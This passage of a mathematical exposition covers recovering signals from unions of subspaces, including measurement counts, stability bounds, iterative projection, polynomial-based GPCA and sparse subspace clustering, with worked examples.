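Let W be one of the sums, with dimension d ≤ M, and let the columns of an n × d matrix B be a basis of W. The map Φ is injective on W exactly when ΦB has rank d, meaning that at least one of its d × d subdeterminants is nonzero. Each subdeterminant is a polynomial in the entries of Φ, and it is not identically zero because some Φ sends the basis vectors to the corresponding d coordinate vectors of R^M. Its zeros therefore have volume zero in the space of matrices, and so do the matrices that are not injective on W. The same holds for the matrices that are not injective on at least one of finitely or countably many sums. A matrix with independent Gaussian entries is therefore injective on the whole union with probability one.

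Blumensath and Davies (2008), in *Sampling Theorems for Signals from the Union of Finite-Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, state that for a finite union, almost all linear maps into R^M are one-to-one on the union if M ≥ d_max, and none are if M is smaller. Lu and Do's theorem covers countable unions, including those in infinite-dimensional spaces, but guarantees only that the choices of d_max measurement vectors that work are dense. An arbitrarily small change can therefore turn any choice into one that works, but this is a weaker result than Blumensath and Davies's because a dense set can have volume zero.

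Some restriction on the number of subspaces is necessary. For example, there are uncountably many lines through the origin of R^3. Any two distinct lines span a plane, so d_max = 2, but together the lines fill R^3, so no linear map into R^2 is injective on their union.

The theory began with radio-like signals, where the subspaces have infinite dimension. For example, a signal might occupy at most three of 100 equal cells in a 1 GHz frequency range. If the engineer knows which three, the possible signals form a subspace and the minimum rate is 30 million samples per second, as Mishali and Eldar (2011) explain in *Sub-Nyquist Sampling*. If she doesn't know, the possible signals form a union of subspaces. The minimum rate then doubles to 60 million because the sum of two members can occupy six cells, but this is still far below the billion required if the gaps are ignored. Anastasio and Cabrelli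 (2009) point out in *Sampling in a Union of Frame Generated Subspaces* that, unlike with finite blocks, the sum of two closed infinite-dimensional subspaces may not be closed, meaning it may lack some of its limit points.

### The count for blocks

When k of G blocks are active, each subspace in the union is a sum of k block subspaces, so the sum of any two involves at most 2k blocks. If the blocks have dimension b and are in general position, with 2k ≤ G and 2kb ≤ n, the largest such sum has dimension 2kb. Determining every signal in the union therefore requires at least 2kb linear measurements, and almost any set of 2kb measurements is sufficient.

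The number of blocks in the dictionary does not affect this count. With ten active planes, 40 measurements are enough to determine an activation in R^768, whether the dictionary has 100 planes or 10,000. If the researcher already knew which ten planes were active, 20 would be enough, so not knowing them doubles the number of measurements needed. Every set of 2k blocks is independent here, so y also determines the active blocks and their contributions. If 2kb is larger than n, the pairwise sums can fill R^n, in which case no linear map with fewer than n measurements is injective.

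### Three planes and three measurements

The three planes in R^4 consist of the vectors (p, 0), (0, q) and (r, r), where p, q and r are pairs of numbers. Suppose the signal x lies in one of these planes. Any two of them span R^4, so injectivity requires at least four measurements, as many as it takes to record x in full. Three measurements are too few because they map the planes into R^3, where any two planes through the origin share a line, so different signals can give the same measurements.

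For example, let Φx = (x_2, x_3, x_1 − x_4). This map sends (1, 0, 0, 1) and its multiples to zero. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) in the first plane and the vector (0, 0, 0, −1) in the second both give y = (0, 0, 1), so this y does not determine the signal. But the vector (2, 1, 0, 0) gives y = (1, 0, 2), and the vectors that give this y are (2 + c, 1, 0, c) for any number c. Such a vector lies in one of the three planes only when c = 0, so this y determines the signal.

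The second case is typical. Two signals have the same image only if their difference is a multiple of (1, 0, 0, 1). For any two of the planes, that vector can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a vector from each. Each plane therefore contains two lines of ambiguous signals. In the first plane, these lines are spanned by (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0). A signal drawn from a Gaussian distribution on the plane lies on either line with probability zero.

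With two measurements, almost any linear map sends each plane onto all of R^2, so every y has one candidate signal in each plane.

The same dimension count works in general. For almost every Φ, the signals in U_i that Φ confuses with a different vector in U_j form a subspace of dimension at most

dim U_i + dim U_j − M.

This is less than dim U_i when M exceeds dim U_j. Accordingly, Blumensath and Davies prove that if every subspace has at most d dimensions, almost all linear maps are one-to-one on almost all of the union whenever M > d. For k active blocks, kb + 1 measurements determine almost every signal, while determining every signal takes 2kb. With ten active planes (k = 10, b = 2), these numbers are 21 and 40.

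"Almost all" assumes a distribution of signals that gives probability zero to any lower-dimensional part of a subspace. The weekday contributions don't have such a distribution, because they occupy only seven points of their plane and each point has positive probability. A map drawn at random, without regard to the seven points, still leaves none of them ambiguous with probability one. But a map that someone chose in advance, or that a network learned, could have a line of ambiguous signals that passes through one of the points, such as Tuesday's.

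Signals close to an ambiguous line are also sensitive to measurement error. Under the map above, (2, 0.01, 0, 0) gives y = (0.01, 0, 2), which determines the signal uniquely. But (0, 0, 0, −2), which lies in a different plane, gives (0, 0, 2), and this differs from y by only 0.01. A measurement error of that size can therefore lead to recovering the second signal instead of the first, though they are about 2.83 apart.

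### Stability and the number of subspaces

To rule out such errors, Lu and Do require that Φ roughly preserve distances. It is stable on the union if there are constants α > 0 and β such that

α ‖x_1 − x_2‖² ≤ ‖Φx_1 − Φx_2‖² ≤ β ‖x_1 − x_2‖²

for all x_1 and x_2 in the union. This is the bi-Lipschitz condition. It implies that two signals whose measurements differ by ε are at most ε/√α apart. As with injectivity, it is enough to check the pairwise sums: the best α is the smallest squared singular value of Φ on any of them, and the best β is the largest. The block restricted isometry constant expresses the same condition for a dictionary acting on block-sparse coefficients, with α = 1 − δ_2k and β = 1 + δ_2k.

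In a finite union, injectivity guarantees that α is positive but not that it is large enough to be useful. Take 1,000 perpendicular lines in R^1000. Two measurements are enough for injectivity, since any two of the lines span a plane. Choose a unit vector on each line and suppose, for simplicity, that all their images have length 1. The images of the lines are 1,000 lines through the origin of a plane, so at least two of them are at most 0.18 degrees apart. With suitable signs, the unit vectors on the two original lines are 1.41 apart, but their images are at most about 0.003 apart. Recovery can therefore magnify a measurement error 450 times.

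More measurements give the images more room. Blumensath and Davies make this precise by choosing one unit vector from each of the L subspaces so that the closest two are as far apart as possible. Call that distance Δ. The images lie in a ball of radius √β, and any two of them are at least √α Δ apart. Balls of radius √α Δ/2 around the images therefore do not overlap, and comparing their total volume with that of a ball that contains them all gives

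M ≥ ln L / ln(4√(β/α)/Δ).

If Δ and β/α stay fixed, M must therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of subspaces. For the perpendicular lines, Δ = √2. With β/α = 1.5, the bound is 6 measurements for a thousand lines and 12 for a million.

A logarithm is also enough. For L subspaces of dimension d, Blumensath and Davies show that a suitably scaled Gaussian matrix changes no squared length in them by more than a fraction δ, with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), if

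M ≥ C (ln(2L) + d ln(12/δ) + t).

The published value of C, 36/(7δ), is too small when δ is small, because the tail bound for Gaussian matrices gives a factor that grows as 1/δ². To make Φ stable on the union, one applies the result to the pairwise sums of its subspaces.

Block structure reduces L. The union with G = 100 and k = 3 has 161,700 supports, or sets of active blocks. Without the block structure, any 3b of the 100b coefficients could be nonzero. The last two columns of the table give ln(2L) + 6b ln 24, which is the bracket above for δ = 1/2 without the term t. Here L counts sets of six blocks with the block structure and sets of 6b coefficients without it, because the difference of two signals can have twice as many active blocks or nonzero coefficients as each signal.

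| b | Measurements for injectivity | Supports with blocks | Supports without blocks | Bracket with blocks | Bracket without blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 161,700 | 161,700 | 41 | 41 |
| 2 | 12 | 161,700 | 8.2 × 10^10 | 60 | 82 |
| 4 | 24 | 161,700 | 3.0 × 10^22 | 98 | 165 |
| 8 | 48 | 161,700 | 5.4 × 10^45 | 174 | 332 |

The minimum number of measurements for injectivity is 6b, with or without the block structure. For stability, blocks of dimension eight cut the sufficient number of measurements almost in half. Eldar and Mishali similarly conclude that, for a fixed number of measurements, a random matrix is substantially more likely to have the block version of the restricted isometry property than the ordinary one.

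### Recovering the signal by iterative projection

In principle, one could recover x by fitting y with each subspace in turn and keeping the best fit, but the number of subspaces usually makes this impractical. Blumensath (2009), in *Sampling and reconstructing signals from a union of linear subspaces*, analyses an iterative method. It starts from x^0 = 0 and repeats

x^(t+1) = P(x^t + μ Φ^T (y − Φx^t)),

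where P replaces a vector by the nearest point of the union. The term in μ moves the estimate so as to reduce the misfit ‖y − Φx^t‖, and P then puts it back on the union.

The guarantee requires β ≤ 1/μ < 1.5α. To see how the constants enter, suppose there is no noise and x lies in the union. Because 1/μ ≥ β, the expression

‖y − Φx^t‖² − 2⟨v − x^t, Φ^T(y − Φx^t)⟩ + (1/μ)‖v − x^t‖²

is at least ‖y − Φv‖² for every v in the union, and x^(t+1) is the v that minimises it. Its value at x^(t+1) is therefore no larger than its value at the true signal x, which is at most (1/μ − α)‖x − x^t‖². On the other hand, ‖y − Φx^(t+1)‖² is at least α‖x − x^(t+1)‖². Each step thus multiplies the squared error by at most 1/(μα) − 1.

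In Blumensath's proof, accounting for noise doubles this factor and adds a term proportional to the squared length of the noise. The doubled factor must be below 1, which requires 1/μ < 1.5α. For α = 0.9, β = 1.1 and μ = 1/1.1, it is 0.44, and after ten steps the error is at most 2.83 times the length of the noise plus 2% of the initial error. If x is near the union but not in it, the bound also includes the distance from x to the union, and Φ's effect on the part of x outside the union counts as noise.

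The method also needs a way to compute P. If the blocks are mutually perpendicular, P keeps the k blocks with the longest contributions. If only one block is active, P projects onto each block's subspace and keeps the longest projection. If several blocks from an overlapping dictionary are active, finding the nearest point of the union is itself a block-sparse approximation problem, which is NP-hard in general.

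Iterating on the coefficients z, with D as the map, avoids this difficulty. P then keeps only the k blocks of z with the largest l2 norms. The condition β < 1.5α becomes δ_2k < 0.2, which is stricter than the δ_2k < 0.414 that suffices for the l2/l1 programme.

Blumensath notes that the proof never uses the linearity of the subspaces, so it holds for any set on which Φ is bi-Lipschitz, provided nearest points exist. A researcher who knew that weekday contributions lie on a circle could therefore project onto the circle instead of onto the whole plane.

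## Finding unknown subspaces with polynomials

Suppose now that the researcher has only data points, each of which lies in one of L unknown subspaces U_1, …, U_L of R^n. She could fit the subspaces if she knew which points belonged together, and she could group the points if she knew the subspaces, but she knows neither. In *Generalized Principal Component Analysis (GPCA)*, Vidal, Ma and Sastry (2005) start without either by fitting polynomials that are zero at every data point, whichever subspace the point comes from.

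### Polynomials that vanish on a union

A subspace of dimension d is the solution set of n − d linear equations, each requiring x to be perpendicular to some normal vector. To describe a union, choose one normal vector a_i for each U_i and multiply the inner products:

p(x) = ⟨a_1, x⟩ ⟨a_2, x⟩ … ⟨a_L, x⟩.

This polynomial vanishes on the whole union because the factor ⟨a_i, x⟩ is zero at every point x of U_i. If x lies outside every subspace, each U_i has a normal vector whose inner product with x is nonzero, so the product of these inner products is also nonzero. The union is therefore exactly the set where all such products vanish. Each product is homogeneous of degree L, meaning that every term multiplies L coordinates together.

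All the polynomials that vanish on a set form its vanishing ideal. For a union of L subspaces, the members of degree at most L generate the ideal, so every other member is a sum of polynomial multiples of them.

The subspaces can be recovered from the gradients of the vanishing polynomials, where the gradient is the vector of n partial derivatives. Let x be a point that lies in U_i and in no other subspace. A vanishing polynomial stays at zero as one moves from x along U_i, so its gradient at x is perpendicular to U_i. Conversely, let a be any normal vector of U_i. For each other subspace, choose a linear factor that vanishes on that subspace but not at x. The product of these factors and ⟨a, y⟩, as a polynomial in y, is a vanishing polynomial of degree L. By the product rule, its gradient at x is a nonzero multiple of a. So U_i consists of exactly the vectors perpendicular to the gradients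 at x of all degree-L vanishing polynomials.

### The algorithm on two lines and a plane

Vidal and colleagues use an example in R^3 in which U_1 is the line along e1, U_2 is the line along e2, and U_3 is the plane x_1 + x_2 = 0. Suppose the data are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) from the lines, and (1, −1, 0), (1, −1, 1), (1, −1, −1) and (0, 0, 1) from the plane. With L = 3 known, the algorithm runs as follows:

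1. Lift each point to the list of all its monomials of degree L. There are "L + n − 1 choose L" of them, here ten, from x_1³ to x_3³. The point (1, −1, 1) becomes a list of ten entries, each 1 or −1.
2. Stack the lifted points as the rows of a matrix and compute its null space. A coefficient vector lies in the null space exactly when its polynomial is zero at every data point.
3. Pick a data point and compute the gradients there of the polynomials found in step 2.
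4. Take the subspace perpendicular to those gradients. Its dimension is n minus the rank of the gradients.
5. Remove the data points that lie in this subspace, and return to step 3 if any remain.

The polynomials are nonlinear in x, but step 2 is ordinary linear algebra because they are linear in their coefficients. In the example, the matrix has six rows, ten columns and rank 6, which leaves four independent cubics:

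- x_1 x_2 (x_1 + x_2)
- x_1 x_3 (x_1 + x_2)
- x_2 x_3 (x_1 + x_2)
- x_3² (x_1 + x_2)

At (1, 0, 0) their gradients are (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), zero and zero. The rank is 2, so the subspace is one-dimensional, the line along e1. At (1, −1, 1) all four gradients are multiples of (1, 1, 0), so the subspace is the plane x_1 + x_2 = 0.

A computer will usually return some other basis of this null space, and its polynomials may not split into linear factors. Finding a basis whose polynomials all split was an unsolved problem, as far as Tsakiris and Vidal knew in *Filtrated Algebraic Subspace Clustering* (2015). The algorithm works with any basis, because the choice doesn't change the space that the gradients span.

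### What a union and a sample determine

A finite union of subspaces, none of which lies inside another, can be split into such subspaces in only one way. Vidal and colleagues take this from a general theorem on algebraic sets, but there is a short proof for subspaces. Suppose U_1 ∪ … ∪ U_N = W_1 ∪ … ∪ W_M, with no inclusions within either list. The W_j together cover U_1. If none of them contained U_1, each would intersect it in a smaller subspace, which has zero volume in U_1, and finitely many of these cannot cover it. So some W_j contains U_1. By the same argument, some U_i contains that W_j, and therefore contains U_1. Since no U_i contains another, U_i = U_1, and so W_j = U_1. Repeating this for every subspace in both lists shows that the lists are the same. The condition is necessary because adding a smaller subspace of U_1 to the list would change the list but not the union.

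A finite sample does not have this property on its own. Any N points lie on N or fewer lines through the origin, so the researcher needs a bound m on the number of subspaces. Tsakiris and Vidal define a sample to be in general position with respect to degree m, where m ≥ L, if the common zeros of the degree-m polynomials that vanish on the sample are exactly the true union. They prove that this holds exactly when every homogeneous polynomial of degree at most m that vanishes on the sample also vanishes on the union. Such a sample always exists, and its size must be at least the number of monomials of degree m minus the number of independent vanishing polynomials. In the example this minimum is 10 − 4 = 6, so the six points are as few as possible.

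The directions of the points matter as well as their number. On a plane, a cubic reduces to a polynomial in two variables with four coefficients, so it takes points in four different directions to force it to vanish on the whole plane. If the points from U_3 lay in only three directions, a fifth cubic would vanish on the data, however many points there were, and the common zeros of the five cubics would be five lines.

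The data in the weekday plane lie in only seven directions. A polynomial of degree six or less that vanishes in all seven must vanish on the whole plane, but one of degree seven need not. When there are seven or more subspaces that meet only at zero, the method needs polynomials of degree seven or higher, and these identify seven lines, one for each day, instead of the plane. Adding examples with stronger or weaker weekday contributions does not help, because a homogeneous polynomial that vanishes at a point also vanishes along the ray through it.

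### One quadratic or four cubics

So far the algorithm has been told that L = 3. Suppose the researcher doesn't know this and tries degree two first. The lifted points now have six monomials and the matrix has rank 5, so a single quadratic vanishes on the data:

x_3 (x_1 + x_2).

The quadratic's zeros are the plane U_3 and the plane x_3 = 0, which contains both lines. The data therefore fit two planes as well as they fit two lines and a plane. Three of the four cubics are this quadratic multiplied by x_1, x_2 or x_3. The fourth, x_1 x_2 (x_1 + x_2), excludes the points of the plane x_3 = 0 outside the three true subspaces.

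When every subspace is a hyperplane (dimension n − 1), the number of subspaces is the lowest degree at which the lifted matrix loses rank. Here that degree is two, which is not the correct number. Choosing the fewest subspaces would merge the lines, while choosing the smallest dimensions would put each data point on its own line. The researcher must therefore fix the number or the dimensions of the subspaces in advance, or choose them by a criterion that balances the two.

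When all the subspaces have the same dimension b, Vidal and colleagues fix the rank rule by projecting the data onto a space of b + 1 dimensions, where each subspace becomes a hyperplane. Almost every projection preserves the number of subspaces and their dimensions. So if each data point has one active block and all blocks are the same size, a large enough sample in general position determines the number of blocks. The ambiguity arises when features differ in dimension.

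### Reading dimensions from the number of polynomials

Counting the vanishing polynomials at several degrees gives more information than finding the first one. The Hilbert function h(d) is the number of linearly independent homogeneous polynomials of degree d that vanish on the union. With enough data in general position, it equals the number of monomials minus the rank of the lifted matrix. In R^3 it takes these values:

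| Degree d | Two lines and a plane | Two planes | Three lines not in one plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 5 | 13 | 10 | 18 |

Two planes and two lines with a plane are indistinguishable at degree two but differ from degree three on.

Derksen, in *Hilbert Series of Subspace Arrangements*, gives a formula for transversal subspaces, which are subspaces whose intersections are all as small as their dimensions allow. Let c_i = n − dim U_i be the codimension of U_i, and for a set S of subspaces let c_S be the sum of their codimensions. Then for d ≥ L,

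h(d) = sum over S of (−1)^|S| × "d + n − 1 − c_S choose n − 1 − c_S",

where the sum runs over all sets S with c_S < n, including the empty set. For two lines and a plane this is

h(d) = (d + 2)(d + 1)/2 − (d + 1) − 2.

The first term counts all monomials of degree d. Vanishing on the plane imposes d + 1 conditions, and vanishing on each line imposes one.

Derksen proves that the values of h at the n degrees from L to L + n − 1 determine all the codimensions. When terms in the formula with the same c_S are collected, their total coefficients are the coefficients of the product of the factors 1 − t^(c_i), up to the power n − 1. In the example these coefficients are 1, −1 and −2, so the product up to t² is 1 − t − 2t². The coefficient of t is −1, so there is one subspace of codimension 1, the plane. Dividing by 1 − t and dropping powers above t² leaves 1 − 2t², so there are two subspaces of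 codimension 2, the lines.

These counts determine the dimensions of the subspaces but not their positions. For example, three lines give the same counts from degree three on whether or not they lie in a common plane. Without transversality, the dimensions of the subspaces and their intersections may not even determine the counts. Derksen compares two sets of three planes in R^4, where the planes in each set share a single line. The planes and all their intersections have the same dimensions in both sets, but ten independent cubics vanish on the planes that together span R^4, and eleven vanish on those that span only three dimensions.

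### Unequal dimensions, one hyperplane at a time

For subspaces of unknown and different dimensions, Vidal and colleagues propose a recursive method that splits the data using polynomials of the lowest possible degree, then tries to split each group again. In the example, this first gives the planes x_3 = 0 and U_3, then divides x_3 = 0 into lines. Tsakiris and Vidal show how this can go wrong. The point (1, −1, 0) lies in both planes. If the algorithm assigns it to x_3 = 0, the second split finds three lines there, including a "ghost" line that is not in the original list.

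Their filtrated algorithm finds the subspace through one chosen point x by enclosing it in smaller and smaller spaces:

1. Find a polynomial of the lowest possible degree that vanishes on the data, and choose a data point x where its gradient is nonzero. The vectors perpendicular to this gradient form a hyperplane V_1 that contains the subspace through x.
2. Look for a polynomial that vanishes on the part of the union inside V_1 but not on all of V_1, and whose gradient at x gives a new direction. Project that gradient onto V_1. The vectors of V_1 perpendicular to it form a smaller space V_2, which still contains the subspace through x.
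3. Repeat step 2 inside V_2, and so on, until every polynomial that vanishes on the remaining part of the union vanishes on the whole enclosing space. That space is the subspace through x.

When the algorithm starts at x = (1, 0, 0), the quadratic's gradient there is (0, 0, 1), so V_1 is the plane x_3 = 0. The union meets this plane in three lines, one of which is the ghost. The cubic x_1 x_2 (x_1 + x_2) vanishes on all three and has gradient (0, 1, 0) at x, so V_2 is the line along e1 and the search ends. The ghost does not affect the result because the algorithm returns only the line through x. When the algorithm starts at (1, −1, 1), the quadratic's gradient there is (1, 1, 0), and the search ends after one step with U_3.

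The number of steps equals the codimension of the subspace, so the dimensions need not be known in advance. After finding one subspace, the algorithm removes its points and starts again. Tsakiris and Vidal prove that, given an upper bound m on the number of subspaces, it recovers the exact number and the dimension and a basis of each, if the subspaces are transversal and the data are in general position with respect to degree m. *Filtrated Spectral Algebraic Subspace Clustering*, a shorter paper on the same approach, also assumes transversality, which rules out one subspace containing another.

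### Noise

With noisy data and at least as many points as monomials, generally no polynomial vanishes at every point. Vidal and colleagues instead keep the polynomials that come closest, which are given by the singular vectors of the lifted matrix with the smallest singular values. They choose how many to keep by balancing the remaining error against the number kept. Keeping a fifth cubic in the example would generally add a second normal vector at points of the plane, and the algorithm would mistake the plane for a line. Tsakiris and Vidal report that small errors in the number of polynomials kept dramatically affect the clustering.

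Any polynomial "nearly vanishes" under a fixed threshold if its coefficients are small enough, as Kera and Hasegawa (2019) point out in *Spurious Vanishing Problem in Approximate Vanishing Ideal*. For example, x_1² equals 1 at (1, 0, 0), but 0.001 x_1² equals only 0.001 there. They therefore scale every coefficient vector to length 1 before comparing polynomials. The method of Vidal and colleagues avoids the problem because its coefficient vectors are singular vectors, which already have length 1, but the problem affects later algorithms that build new polynomials by combining earlier ones.

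Vidal and colleagues tested their method on two to four random planes in R^3, with 200 points per plane and noise of up to 5%. The error was about half that of an earlier method that factorised the polynomial, but it rose rapidly with the number of planes. The method also provided good starting points for iterative algorithms that alternate between assigning points to subspaces and refitting the subspaces.

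A more robust variant uses only the single best polynomial. It computes the gradient at every data point, treats two points as similar if their gradients are nearly parallel, and clusters the points by similarity. This is justified for hyperplanes, because each has only one normal direction. For smaller subspaces, two points in the same subspace can have perpendicular gradients. For example, the quadratic x_1 x_4 − x_2 x_3 vanishes on all three planes in R^4 from the earlier sections. Its gradient is e4 at e1 and −e3 at e2, although both points lie in the first plane.

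Tsakiris and Vidal therefore run a noise-tolerant filtration from every data point. They project points onto each enclosing space, discard those that lie too far from it, and measure similarity by how much of a point's length remains after projection. This version needs the number of subspaces as an input. They tested it on three random subspaces of R^9 with 200 points each. The table gives the percentage of wrongly clustered points when the noise had standard deviation 0.05. The last column is for a method that writes each point as a sparse combination of the others.

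| Dimensions of the subspaces | Filtrations | Angles between gradients | Sparse combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 58 | 0 |
| 3, 3, 3 | 1 | 60 | 0 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 3 | 36 | 49 |
| 6, 7, 8 | 2 | 17 | 20 |
| 8, 8, 8 | 14 | 11 | 55 |

Filtrations have a large advantage over sparse combinations only when some subspaces have nearly as many dimensions as the whole space. A weekday plane in R^768 has only two of the 768.

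### The cost of lifting

Lifting a single activation with n = 768 produces 295,296 quadratic monomials, enough for only two subspaces, or about 75.8 million cubic monomials, enough for only three. Computing the null space takes a number of operations proportional to the number of data points times the square of the number of monomials, which for cubics is about 5.7 × 10^15 operations per data point. The noise-tolerant filtrations need even more computation because they repeat a similar calculation at every step for every point.

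Projecting the data first removes most of the dependence on n. Three planes in R^768 become three planes in R^3, where there are only ten cubic monomials. But Vidal and colleagues say it is unclear which projection to choose when the data are noisy. Projection also brings the subspaces closer together. With 1,000 planes, at least two are within about five degrees of each other after projection to R^3, and the polynomial that separates them all has degree 1,000.

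There are far more subspaces when each activation is a sum of several blocks. With 1,000 blocks and two active at a time, there are 499,500 subspaces. In a large space, sums that share a block overlap more than transversality allows, so neither Derksen's formula nor the guarantee for the filtrated algorithm covers them. The gradient argument still applies, because it needs only a point that lies in exactly one of the subspaces. If the blocks are planes, each sum has four dimensions, and projection reduces the problem to five variables. The polynomial then has degree 499,500 and about 2.6 × 10^21 coefficients, and determining it takes almost as many data points. At this scale, the method proves that the subspaces are identifiable in principle but is impractical for finding them.

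## Finding unknown subspaces by writing points in terms of one another

Elhamifar and Vidal designed sparse subspace clustering to find unknown subspaces by solving convex problems instead of fitting polynomials. It is the method of sparse combinations that Tsakiris and Vidal compared with their own. The data are of the same kind, with N points x_1, …, x_N that each lie in one of L unknown subspaces U_1, …, U_L of R^n.

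### From points to clusters

A point in a b-dimensional subspace is a combination of any b linearly independent points from that subspace. Writing it with points from elsewhere usually takes more points or larger coefficients. The method uses this as follows:

1. Scale every point to length 1.
2. For each x_i, find the coefficients c_ij with the smallest total absolute value (the l1 norm) such that x_i is the sum of c_ij x_j over all j ≠ i.
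3. Build a graph with one node per point, and give the edge between i and j the weight |c_ij| + |c_ji|.
4. Cut the graph into L groups by spectral clustering. Divide each weight by the square root of the product of the total weights at its two nodes, and subtract the resulting matrix from the identity. This gives the normalised Laplacian, which has one zero eigenvalue for each connected component of the graph. The eigenvectors of its L smallest eigenvalues assign L numbers to each point, and a standard clustering algorithm groups the points by these numbers.
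5. Fit a subspace to each group.

The method does not need the dimensions of the subspaces. If L is also unknown, *A Geometric Analysis of Subspace Clustering with Outliers* (Soltanolkotabi and Candès, 2012) estimates it from the largest gap between successive eigenvalues.

Suppose the data contain each of the seven weekday vectors once. Of all the ways to write Tuesday in terms of the other days, −0.555 Friday − 0.555 Saturday has the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, 1.11. Using Monday and Wednesday, Tuesday's neighbours on the circle, gives 1.60. Friday and Saturday give a smaller sum because negative coefficients are allowed and the negatives of these two vectors are only 25.7 degrees from Tuesday. Each day is linked in this way to the two days almost opposite it, and the links form a single ring: Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday and back to Monday.

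With noisy data, step 2 minimises the l1 norm plus λ/2 times the squared error of the fit. A point x_i gets no neighbours when λ is at most 1 divided by the largest absolute inner product between x_i and another point.

### When every neighbour is correct

Soltanolkotabi and Candès say that the data have the subspace detection property if, for every point, the optimal coefficients are nonzero only on points from the same subspace.

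Independent subspaces always have this property, provided the other points of each subspace still span it when one is left out. Suppose x_i lies in U_1 and some combination for it uses points from other subspaces. Subtracting the terms from U_1 from both sides leaves a vector in U_1 on the left and a vector in the sum of the other subspaces on the right. These two spaces meet only at zero, so the terms from outside U_1 sum to zero, and dropping them lowers the objective. The argument doesn't depend on how the points are distributed, but it doesn't apply under superposition, where the subspaces can't be independent.

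For disjoint subspaces, the distribution of the points matters. Elhamifar and Vidal prove that every vector of U_i gets correct neighbours if and only if every nonzero vector that lies both in U_i and in the sum of the other subspaces can be written with coefficients of smaller l1 norm using the points of U_i than using the other points.

This is hard to check, so they also give a sufficient condition. Choose b linearly independent points of U_i so that the smallest singular value σ of the matrix they form is as large as possible. Let θ be the smallest principal angle between U_i and any other subspace. The condition is

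σ > √b cos θ.

To see why, let x be a vector of length 1 in U_i. It can be written as a combination of the b chosen points with coefficients whose ℓ1 norm is at most √b/σ. Points of the other subspaces have inner products of at most cos θ with x, so writing x in terms of them requires coefficients with an ℓ1 norm of at least 1/cos θ. The condition makes the first norm smaller than the second.

In the weekday plane, the best pair of days is two days apart, such as Monday and Wednesday, and gives σ = 0.882. The condition then requires every other subspace to be more than 51.4 degrees away. Since σ is at most 1, cos θ must always be below 1/√b, so the condition becomes stricter as the dimension grows.

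### Inradius and dual directions

Soltanolkotabi and Candés obtain a weaker requirement by looking at the actual data points of the other subspaces instead of at every direction in them. Their condition uses three quantities:

- **Inradius.** For a point x_i in U_1, take the convex hull of the other points of U_1 and their negatives. The inradius r is the radius of the largest ball within U_1 that fits inside this hull. It is small if the points crowd around a few directions.
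- **Dual direction.** Among the vectors ν in U_1 with |⟨x_j, ν⟩| ≤ 1 for all other points x_j of U_1, find those with the largest ⟨x_i, ν⟩, and take the shortest. This is the dual point of x_i, and scaling it to length 1 gives the dual direction.
- **Incoherence.** This is the largest absolute inner product μ between a dual direction of U_1 and a data point of another subspace.

If μ is smaller than the inradius for every point of U_1, then all points of U_1 have correct neighbours. If this holds for every subspace, the data have the subspace detection property.

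The proof again compares the ℓ1 norms of the coefficients. By linear programming duality, ⟨x_i, ν⟩ at the dual point equals the smallest ℓ1 norm needed to write x_i with points of U_1. The length of ν is at most 1/r, because a longer ν would have an inner product above 1 with some vector in the ball. So μ < r implies |⟨x_j, ν⟩| < 1 for every x_j outside U_1. For any combination x_i = Σ c_j x_j of data points, ⟨x_i, ν⟩ = Σ c_j ⟨x_j, ν⟩ ≤ Σ |c_j|, and the inequality is strict if the combination uses a point outside U_1. Such a combination therefore has a larger ℓ1 norm than the best one inside U_1.

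For the weekday plane, r is 0.901, which is the cosine of 25.7 degrees, and each day's dual direction is the day itself. The days therefore have correct neighbours if every point of the other subspaces is more than 25.7 degrees from both each day and its negative.

Suppose each of the three planes in R^4 from the earlier sections contains seven points, evenly spaced around the unit circle. The largest cosine between planes is 0.707, which is above the 0.623 that Elhamifar and Vidal's condition allows but below the 0.901 that the other condition allows. The data therefore have the subspace detection property, although each plane lies in the sum of the other two. Writing a point of the third plane in terms of other points in its plane takes coefficients whose absolute values sum to 1.11, while using points from the other planes takes a sum of at least 1.41.

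Even intersecting subspaces can satisfy the geometric condition. Suppose a second plane shares a line with the weekday plane and is otherwise perpendicular to it. The smallest principal angle is zero, so Elhamifar and Vidal's condition fails. But if every data point in the second plane is at least 30 degrees from the shared line, its projection onto the weekday plane has length at most 0.866, which is short enough that every day still has correct neighbours.

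### Affinity and random points

In many dimensions, a randomly chosen point is rarely close to any given line, so a line shared by two subspaces interferes less with recovering them. Soltanolkotabi and Candès make this precise with the affinity between two subspaces, which is the square root of the sum of the squared cosines of their principal angles. For two b-dimensional subspaces it ranges from 0 to √b, so dividing by √b gives a normalised affinity that is 1 only if the subspaces coincide.

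Fix the subspaces and draw ρb + 1 points uniformly at random from the unit sphere of each. The subspace detection property then holds with probability at least

1 − N e^(−√ρ b) − 2e^(−2t)/(ρb(ρb + 1))

if the normalised affinity of every pair is below

c(ρ) √(ln ρ) / (4√2 (2 ln N + t)).

Here t > 0 is arbitrary, and c(ρ) is positive and can be taken as 1/√8 once ρ is large enough. The bound comes from the geometric condition. With high probability the inradius is at least c(ρ)√(ln ρ)/√(2b), while a random point of one subspace and a random direction of another have a root-mean-square inner product of affinity/b. Up to logarithms, the inradius is larger than this inner product when the affinity is below a constant times √b.

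If the subspaces are also random, a sufficient condition is

b < c(ρ)² ln ρ · n / (12 ln N).

Their dimension can thus be almost proportional to n, whereas the condition based on the smallest angle allows at most a multiple of √n.

These probability bounds are weak for small blocks. The theorem caps ρ at e^(b/2), which is 2.72 for planes, and the term N e^(−√ρ b) then exceeds 1 once there are 28 points. For a feature like the weekday plane, one has to check the geometric condition directly on the data.

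### What simulations show

Soltanolkotabi and Candès generated two 10-dimensional subspaces of R^200 that shared s dimensions, and drew 200 points from each. Over 20 repetitions, the subspace detection property held up to s = 3, and the clustering error was zero up to s = 6. The theorem's conditions are much stricter, and with 20 points per dimension they allow two subspaces to share a line only if the subspaces have more than 76,000 dimensions.

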